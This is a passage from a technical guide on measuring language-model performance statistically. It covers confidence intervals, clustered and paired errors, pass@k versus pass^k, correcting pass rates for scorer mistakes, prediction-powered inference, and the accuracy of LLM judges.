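| F1 score | Bayesian, based on the counts of right and wrong verdicts |

The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that these intervals use as their prior. With rates drawn from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. The Wilson interval needs no prior and also did well, so the case against the normal interval doesn't depend on the choice of prior. At 100 questions, though, the intervals differ little in practice, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

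For a mean of fractional scores, p(1 − p) is the wrong measure of spread. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the variance of the scores themselves:

standard error = √(variance of the scores / n)

The standard error of the mean is 0.03 for system Y and 0 for system X, because X's scores don't vary. The pass/fail formula would give 0.03 for both.

### Questions that belong together

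These formulas assume that each question adds independent information. Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions about each, and a model gets all ten questions right when it understands a passage and all ten wrong when it misreads it. The test then has 10 independent results, not 100. Treating them as 100 makes the confidence interval about three times too narrow.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

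clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − mean)(sⱼ − mean))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions from the same group, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was as informative as a test with about a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10.

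Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction still gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations, only the Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size.

Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. In *Incident-Arena*, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 59% comes from 300 trials on only 20 tasks. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 65%. The published interval, computed by resampling whole tasks, is 43% to 74%.

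More attempts at the same 20 tasks wouldn't narrow that interval much. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the questions reduces only prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the mean by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

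### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the comparison should use the difference on each question. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 72. Both are right on 70, only A is right on 10, only B is right on 2, and both are wrong on 18. Treating the results as separate samples gives A a lead of 8 points with a margin of error of 12, so A might not be better. Using the question-by-question differences gives the same lead with a margin of error of 6.6 points, which is smaller than the lead and so excludes a tie.

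The margin shrinks because both models find many of the same questions easy or hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out. In general:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores. But the evidence in the example comes from only the 12 questions where the models differ, so the normal approximation is again doubtful.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, uses both corrections. Many of its tasks are variants of the same scenario, so its error estimates resample the 146 scenarios instead of the individual tasks. In comparisons paired by task, Claude Opus 5.5 leads each of the next three models by 7.7 to 10.0 points, but the results don't separate those three from each other.

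Leaderboards also compare many pairs of models, which makes false differences more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six models on 1,497 questions and concludes that claims about their order need both paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs.

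### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model may pass a question on one try and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a 70% success rate and five tries, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 16.8%. Pass@k suits a task where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Pass^k is more relevant to an agent that processes refunds, since each customer gets only one try.

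A model's average success rate doesn't determine its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, or its pass^5, the chance that all five do. If a model always passes 70% of the questions and always fails the rest, both are 70%. With the same average, pass@5 can be as high as 99.8% and pass^5 as low as 16.8%, but only if every question has the same 70% chance of success.

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on all 507 of their business tasks. The table shows four of the 18 models.

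| Model | Average success rate | Passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude had nearly twice as many tasks that it always passed and more than twice as many that it always failed. A company could give Claude the 241 tasks it always passed and keep the rest for people. GPT-5.4 is less predictable, so its work would need more checking. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved few of them reliably.

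If Claude's chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed all 20 tries on about 0.03% of tasks instead of 48%. A developer therefore can't estimate pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k, and has to calculate it from each task's own results.

There are two common ways to estimate pass^k, the chance that a model passes a task on all k tries. If the model passed c of N tries, the first method gives (c/N)^k, and the second gives the share of all possible sets of k tries that contain only passes. The second is right on average but gives 0 whenever c is less than k. Li and colleagues chose the first because it distinguishes better between models on hard tasks. It tends to overestimate, since a task passed 19 times out of 20 still scores 36% on pass^20. GPT-5.4's published pass^20 is 30.6%, although it passed only 25.2% of tasks every time. Claude's published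 47.5% equals the share of tasks it passed every time, so it may come from the second method.

### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Pass@k also needs many tries before it gives stable rankings. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing it with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. With a uniform prior for each question, the estimate for a question that a model passed c times in N tries is:

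q = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

The model's score is the average of q over all M questions, and its uncertainty is:

standard deviation = (1/M) × √(sum over questions of q(1 − q) / (N + 3))

The same approach works with more than two outcomes. A developer could give correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions each their own weight, which makes the treatment of abstentions explicit. Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

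They tested the method on 11 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 tries per problem. On two of the sets, the ranking settled into its final order after an average of 44 and 27 tries, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. However, that final order was the ranking by average success rate over all 80 tries. Pass@k measures something else, so there was no particular reason to expect it to reach that order quickly, or at all.

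The Bayesian score also ranks models exactly as the plain average does, because it is just a rescaled version of it:

score = (N × average + 1) / (N + 2)

The experiments therefore support using averages rather than pass@k to rank models by typical success, but they don't support choosing the Bayesian score over the plain average. The Bayesian method's contribution is its estimate of uncertainty. In one simulation, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 tries per question, the method ranked them correctly only 84% of the time, and it needed about 200 tries to reach 95%.

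The uncertainty covers only the variation between tries on a fixed set of questions. Judging whether the ranking would hold on new questions would also require an estimate of data noise. The uniform prior has a strong effect when there are few tries. If a model passes all 30 questions on a single try each, the estimated success rate q is 2/3 for every question, and the 95% interval for the model's average success rate runs from about 58% to 75%, compared with 89% to 100% for the Wilson interval.

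## What happens to a pass rate when the scorer makes mistakes?

The confidence intervals for a perfect scorer cover only chance. A scorer that makes mistakes also shifts the pass rate itself.

Suppose a share p of a system's answers are good. The scorer rejects a share b of the good answers (the false-fail rate) and accepts a share a of the bad ones (the false-pass rate). The answers that pass are the good ones it keeps plus the bad ones it lets through:

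reported pass rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Many papers call 1 − b the scorer's sensitivity and 1 − a its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to show that the reported rate is too high when p is below a/(a + b) and too low when p is above it. With a = 30% and b = 10%, that threshold is 75%. A system that is right 50% of the time gets a reported rate of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

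In the simulations, each test had 1,000 answers, so the usual 95% interval was narrow. For most values of p, it almost never contained the true rate.

If a and b are the same for every system, the damage to a comparison is limited:

reported difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

When a scorer has the same error rates on two systems, its mistakes shrink the gap between their pass rates, but the better system still scores higher on average as long as the false-pass and false-fail rates add up to less than 1. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when the error rates differ between systems.

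### A reversed ranking

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions. System 1 gets 60 right and answers briefly. System 2 gets 70 right but writes longer answers in its own words. The scorer accepts 30% of each system's wrong answers. It rejects 5% of system 1's correct answers and 20% of system 2's, because it compares wording and so penalises answers like museum answer B.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
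| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers | 60 | 70 |
| Good answers that pass | 57 | 56 |
| Bad answers that pass | 12 | 9 |
| Reported pass rate | 69% | 65% |

System 2 is ten points better, but its reported rate is four points lower. The size of the distortion follows from each system's signed error, the reported rate minus the true one:

signed error = a(1 − p) − bp

reported difference = true difference + (signed error of system 1 − signed error of system 2)

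System 1's signed error is 12 − 3 = +9 points and system 2's is 9 − 14 = −5 points. These errors change the true difference of −10 points to a measured difference of −10 + 9 − (−5) = +4 points.

Similar reversals occur with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower under one judge and 11.5 points lower under the other. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. For one judge, Mistral Large, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

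### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the invented example, the scorer marks 85% of system 1's answers correctly and 77% of system 2's, or 81% overall. The overall figure doesn't distinguish mistakes that raise a pass rate from mistakes that lower it. Suppose a scorer marks 5% of each system's answers incorrectly. If all the mistakes raise both pass rates, the difference between the rates stays the same, but if they raise one system's rate and lower the other's, the difference changes by ten percentage points.

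When two systems have the same number of answers, scoring errors can change the gap between their pass rates by at most twice the overall error rate. This limit is too loose to be very useful, since a scorer with 95% accuracy could still reverse any lead of less than ten percentage points.

A scorer's mistakes can fall almost entirely in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer should contain. Overall, 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. It marked 10.4% of the missing points as present but only 0.1% of the present points as missing, so nearly every mistake raised a score. On average, an answer got credit for about half a point too many out of ten. A weak model would gain more from this leniency than a strong one, because its answers leave out more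 points.

Zhu recommends publishing the two error rates separately and breaking them down by checklist item. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few items might prevent many of the mistakes.

### One scorer, six prompts

The same problem arises when researchers compare prompts instead of systems. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied whether pressure from a user leads models to make things up. Six models answered 180 questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. Some prompts were neutral, while others pressured the model, for example by insisting that an invented film was real.

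The scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about the invented thing. It used fixed rules and sent unclear cases to an LLM judge. Crayton compared the scorer's labels with those of another language model, Mistral Large 3, on 288 answers spread evenly over the models and prompts. The scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916, with flagged answers as the positive class.

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that the scorer flagged, ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. A test across the six prompts did not establish that the rates differ (p = 0.105). Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 harmless answers per prompt, and the sample had between 20 and 38.

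A stronger test used the same 300 combinations of model and question under four prompts. Mistral Large 3 and a second model, MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 answers. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The "certainty" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and the "confidence" prompt also claimed that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedges. The "assumption" prompt told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. For each pair of prompts, the table shows the rate of unsupported claims under the first minus the rate under the second, in percentage points.

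| Comparison | Scorer | Mistral Large 3 (95% interval) | MiniMax M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty vs neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence vs neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence vs assumption | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The effect of the certainty prompt fell from 9.3 points to 2.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The other two effects kept their direction. The scorer overstated the second by 4.3 points based on Mistral Large 3's ratings but by 0.6 based on MiniMax M3's, so the size of that error depends on which rater is right.

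No person labelled any of the answers. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of them, and their agreement on the rest doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Changing seven of Mistral Large 3's 600 labels could reduce the 2.3-point effect to zero, while eliminating the third effect would take 50 changes. The study is therefore good evidence that a scorer with a high F1 can disagree with another rater about a reported effect, but weaker evidence about the true size of the effects.

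The scorer's measured quality also depended on which answers Crayton checked. On a separate sample of 550 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, its F1 was 0.669.

### Equal accuracy, different conclusions

Developers face the same problem when they choose between groundedness scorers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of these scorers on 11 datasets with human labels. They ranked the scorers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a scorer accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The two best, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, scored 77.4% and 76.2%.

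The two scorers gave similar scores but often flagged different claims. On five of Godbole and Jia's 14 datasets (four of which are parts of one original dataset), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either scorer were flagged by both. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the scorer.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how a scorer's errors divide between false passes and false fails. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same two rates swapped. If 20% of a system's claims lack support, GPT-4 Turbo would flag 36% of all the claims, and a scorer with exactly swapped rates would flag 51%, although both have a balanced accuracy of 60.5%.

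GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy when scoring summaries of media interviews, but GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and the MiniCheck model overstated it by 11.2. When one unsupported claim was enough to count a whole summary as bad, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. Researchers could conclude that the task was nearly solved or that much work remained, depending on which scorer they used.

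Godbole and Jia also report that GPT-4 Turbo ordered 26% of pairs of systems incorrectly and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%. They counted a pair as incorrect if the scorer found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they showed. No scorer significantly favoured a system that the human labels showed to be significantly worse, but most of the systems were too similar, and the samples too small, to test for such reversals properly.

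The study does suggest how a reversal could happen. All five scorers tended to accept unsupported claims that copied the document's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. A system that copies would therefore get more false passes, and one that paraphrases would get more false fails, as system 2 does in the invented example.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a and b are known, the developer can solve the formula for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

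corrected pass rate = (reported pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

For system 1, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 60%. For system 2, it gives 0.35 / 0.50 = 70%, which restores the right order. But if the developer measures the error rates on system 1 and uses them for both systems, system 2's corrected rate is 0.35 / 0.65 = 54%, and its apparent deficit widens from four points to six.

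Godbole and Jia observed this failure on real answers. They measured the error rates of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on one system, used them to correct the results of five others, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also adjusted the scorer's threshold until its overall rate matched the human labels for the first system. The table shows the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

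| Material | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen correction | Adjusted threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Text written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction increased the error in three of the four cases. It did especially badly when the error rates came from the system with the fewest unsupported claims, because there were too few of these claims to estimate reliably how often the scorer misses them. Adjusting the threshold worked much better, but only when the threshold was chosen to match the overall rate. Choosing it to maximise balanced accuracy increased the error in all four cases.

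Even with separate error rates for each system, the correction has a cost. Developers usually estimate a and b from an audit sample, a set of answers that people have also labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the standard error as:

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁) / (1 − a − b)

Here r is the reported rate, n is the number of scored answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the audit sample. Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies the uncertainty. If a and b are both 40%, the standard error is five times the square root.

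Suppose the developer scores 1,000 of system 1's answers and audits another 100, of which 40 are bad and 60 good. The uncorrected rate is 69% with a margin of error of 3 points, so its interval excludes the true rate of 60%. The corrected rate is 60% with a margin of 11 points. If the developer ignored the scorer and used only the 100 human labels, the margin would be slightly smaller, at 9.6 points.

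Lee and colleagues found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. None of the seven LLM judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected result to be more precise than the human labels alone. On another test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

Crayton's study shows how much uncertainty correcting for scorer errors can add. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using error rates estimated separately for each prompt from 48 audited answers, cut the estimated effect of the confidence prompt from 11.3 points to 3.2. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate ran from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to show whether the prompt had any effect. The correction also overshot Mistral Large 3's figure of 7.0 points, though Crayton describes it as moving the estimate towards that figure. The corrected estimate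 was 3.8 points below it, compared with 4.3 points above it before the correction.

The formula can also give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible, when the reported rate is below a. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar. Its judge wrongly matched 3.2% of dissimilar pairs, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs.

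### Prediction-powered inference

A more precise method starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to improve on them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small labelled sample with many machine predictions. For a pass rate, it can be written as:

estimate = human pass rate in the audit + λ × (scorer's pass rate on the other answers − scorer's pass rate in the audit)

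The weight λ determines how much the scorer's verdicts affect the estimate. Suppose people accept 63 of 100 audited answers, while the scorer passes 71 of them and 69% of the other 1,000. The scorer's pass rate is two points higher on the audited answers than on the rest, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 63 − 2 = 61%.

The scorer's bias cancels because it affects both of the scorer's pass rates equally. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed weight λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. The original method uses λ = 1, which can be less precise than the human labels alone if the scorer is poor. *PPI++* (2023) instead chooses λ from the data. If the scorer is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

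For system 1, the best weight is about 0.66, and the margin of error falls to 7.2 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave a margin of 11 points with the same data because it uses the audit only to estimate a and b, not to estimate the pass rate directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds the PPI++ method more precise for pass/fail verdicts.

Prediction-powered inference needs an audit sample that represents the test, ideally a random selection from the same system's answers. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the audit's share of good answers differs from the test's. The Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates such a difference, but only if the error rates a and b stay the same. This appeals to developers who want to reuse an old audit for a new model, although the results of Godbole and Jia suggest that the error rates often don't carry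 over.

Fiedler compared the methods on the biology questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The true lead was 4.8.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
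| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the reversal much worse, and using separate rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead by ten points, and its interval excluded the true value. The method should be right on average with random audits, so the labelled answers may have been unrepresentative. With a judge this weak, the estimate depends mostly on those labels. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges were better, PPI++ came within about a point of the true value.

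### How many labels a small test needs

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to small tests. The paper's recommendations come mainly from simulations:

- Choose the answers for human labelling at random, and label at least 30 for each system or prompt. The package refuses to give results with fewer than 15.
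- Develop the judge on separate data. Otherwise it may fit the audited answers unusually well, and the correction will be too small.
- Calculate ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Aim for at least 0.4, and discard the judge if the value is below 0.2.
- Apply the correction however well the judge agrees with people.
- Avoid bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items.

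The value of ρ² determines how much the judge adds. If people label m of N answers, the result is about as precise as one from a larger number of human labels alone:

effective number of labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

For system 1, ρ² is about 0.47, so 100 labels among 1,100 answers give about the same precision as 176 labels would without the scorer. With a ρ² of 0.4, 30 labels among 300 answers are equivalent to 47. Arawjo points out that a gain of 17 labels may not justify the work of building a judge.

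The advice to correct even a judge with high agreement comes from simulations. With ratings on a five-point scale, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was between about 0.8 and 0.9, a range usually described as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 still produced false findings in about 37% of simulated studies.

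Arawjo also gives an example with real essays. Six LLM judges rated 860 essays on four topics, and their average rating had a weighted κ of 0.66 with human scores on a sample of 120. The uncorrected ratings showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis (p = 0.31).

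When Arawjo redrew the sample of 120 essays 300 times, the corrected analysis led to a false finding in 3.7% of the draws. Using the human scores alone gave the same rate. The example therefore shows that the correction prevents a false finding, but the evidence that a judge helps detect real differences comes from the simulations.

Thirty labels are enough for the method to work properly, but the estimate is still imprecise. If the method makes those 30 labels as informative as 47, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If systems 1 and 2 each had 30 labels, on separate questions, the margin for the difference between them would be about 19 points, nearly twice the true difference of 10.

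## Which improvements have evidence behind them?

Statistical corrections can make a pass rate more accurate, but they don't change the individual verdicts behind it. A scorer that accepts museum answer C, which swaps the two times, will still accept it after any correction. Researchers have proposed several ways to get better verdicts, some with much more evidence than others.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge's prompt usually contains the question, the model's answer, instructions for grading and either the reference answer or the source text.

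Unlike a word count, a judge can match each time to its day. Given the question about Sundays and the reference "11 am", it should accept B and reject C. It would also need the passage to check B's remark about weekdays.

LLM judges do well on short factual answers, and most of their mistakes there come from rejecting good answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, found that a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge accepted 3% of the bad answers and rejected 15% of the good ones, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. It therefore gave GPT-4o a pass rate of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters.

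*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers against references produced 5 false passes and 66 false fails, mostly because the references were incomplete. The researchers then gave the judges facts retrieved from elsewhere, and average scores on 26 correct answers that the references didn't cover rose from about 0.3 to between 0.65 and 0.78. Since all 26 answers were correct, this comparison can't show whether the extra facts also made the judges accept more wrong answers.

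Results are more mixed for longer writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that report correlations between judges and experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low ones come mainly from open-ended counselling and clinical texts rated on several qualities. A judge can be biased even when the correlation is high, because one that scores every text exactly one point higher than the experts do still has a correlation of 1.

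*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measures agreement instead, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On 320 summaries, two recent open models scored between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency they scored −0.42 and −0.11, worse than chance. The grading instructions may partly explain the low fluency scores, since they asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

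### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge's own knowledge can also conflict with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 judges and four sets of questions. For each question, they wrote one answer matching the true reference and one matching a false replacement. Each judge graded both answers against each reference and was supposed to accept whichever answer matched the reference it was given.

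The replacement was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the random replacement was a person with no connection to football. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly.

| Judge | True reference | Random replacement | True reference | Plausible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
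| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The true-reference figures differ because the two tests used different questions and wrong answers.)

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Most mistakes were rejections of matching answers. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own knowledge, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

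This matters most when facts change. If the museum moves its Sunday opening to noon and the developer updates the reference, a judge that relies on the old time may reject the correct answer. But ignoring the reference helps when the reference is wrong, as some were in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. The experiment counts every judgment that ignores the reference as an error.

Lee and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor more detailed instructions, worked examples or prompts to reason step by step solve the problem. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one. The problem therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge, and newer reasoning models may largely avoid it.

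### Judges that approve known failures

Judges can also be too lenient. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) had two models diagnose 40 rare medical cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. Two doctors and two senior clinical interns scored the answers on seven qualities, including diagnosis, reasoning and clarity of writing.

The researchers asked four LLM judges to score 142 failures, which were answers that the human graders had given 0.25 or less out of 1. Each judge received the case, the grading rubric, the full answer and the correct diagnosis. A score of at least 0.75 counted as approval.

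| Judge | Valid scores | Failures approved | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (medical model) | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

In one case, the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The model's reasoning included signs of it, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The human experts scored the model's answer 0, and the automated judges scored it 1.

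The paper describes GPT-4o mini as approving 47.9% of "clinically incorrect outputs", but that figure combines failures on all seven qualities. GPT-4o mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, for which the prompt contained the correct answer. It approved 97% of the failures in considering alternative diagnoses, for which the prompt contained no reference answer. Llama, the weaker judge, approved 81% of the wrong diagnoses, so having the correct answer did little to help it.

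These results are strong evidence against using small models as medical judges, but weaker evidence about current large ones. The test also contained no good answers, so a judge that rejected everything would have had a perfect approval rate of 0%. The rates therefore can't show which judge is best overall.

M. and colleagues also report that HuatuoGPT favours its own answers, which it scored 0.096 higher than the other judges did. But a judge that approves every failure would probably score any model's answers higher, so this could be general leniency. GPT-4o mini's smaller gap (0.051) is harder to explain by leniency, because that model was the strictest of the four judges on the failures.

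### One rubric or many criteria?

A rubric describes what each score means, which should leave less room for a judge's own preferences. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared ways of using a rubric. The simplest puts the whole rubric in a single prompt. The others have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, tune the prompt automatically on artificial examples, or split the grading into smaller parts.

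The table shows the errors with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each error is the average distance between the judge's scores and experts' scores, adjusted so that tests with different scales are comparable. The tests cover school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers about biology, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
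| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Tuned prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Weighted criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| One checklist item at a time | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |

The report's main finding is that the single rubric lowered the error by 9 to 25 percentage points against a baseline, but this reduction measures the benefit of a better judge. The baseline judges received the same rubric and were weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older 13-billion-parameter model, for the harmful requests. The study did not include a comparison with a judge that received no rubric.

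The comparison between methods is more informative, but some of the worst results look like faults. On the DNA orders, four judges had exactly the same error, 0.188, with the tuned prompt. Four judges also had almost identical errors on the harmful requests with the rewritten rubric. Different models are unlikely to make equally large errors unless the prompt leads them all towards the same scores. The results are therefore better evidence for starting with a simple rubric than for detailed rubrics being harmful.

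On each of two tests, Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three people who had no expert training. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays, but the difference on the biology answers was too small to be reliable. They estimated that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the people.

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, report much better results from separate criteria. Their method, DeCE, was designed for long answers to legal questions with expert reference answers. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) splits the answer into factual elements and checks each against the reference. It also turns the required parts of the reference into criteria and checks whether the answer meets them:

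precision = elements supported by the reference / all elements in the answer

recall = criteria that the answer meets / all criteria

The recall score is a form of coverage. With DeCE, experts don't have to write the list of relevant facts, but they still have to write the reference answer. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the model extracted and revised 12% of them.

To compare DeCE with other scorers, Yu and colleagues combined precision and recall into F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

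F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

With the reference "11 am on Sundays", answer B has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/2, because the reference doesn't mention the two-hour difference. Its F2 is 0.83. Answer C gets 0 because both of its elements lack support and it misses the only criterion.

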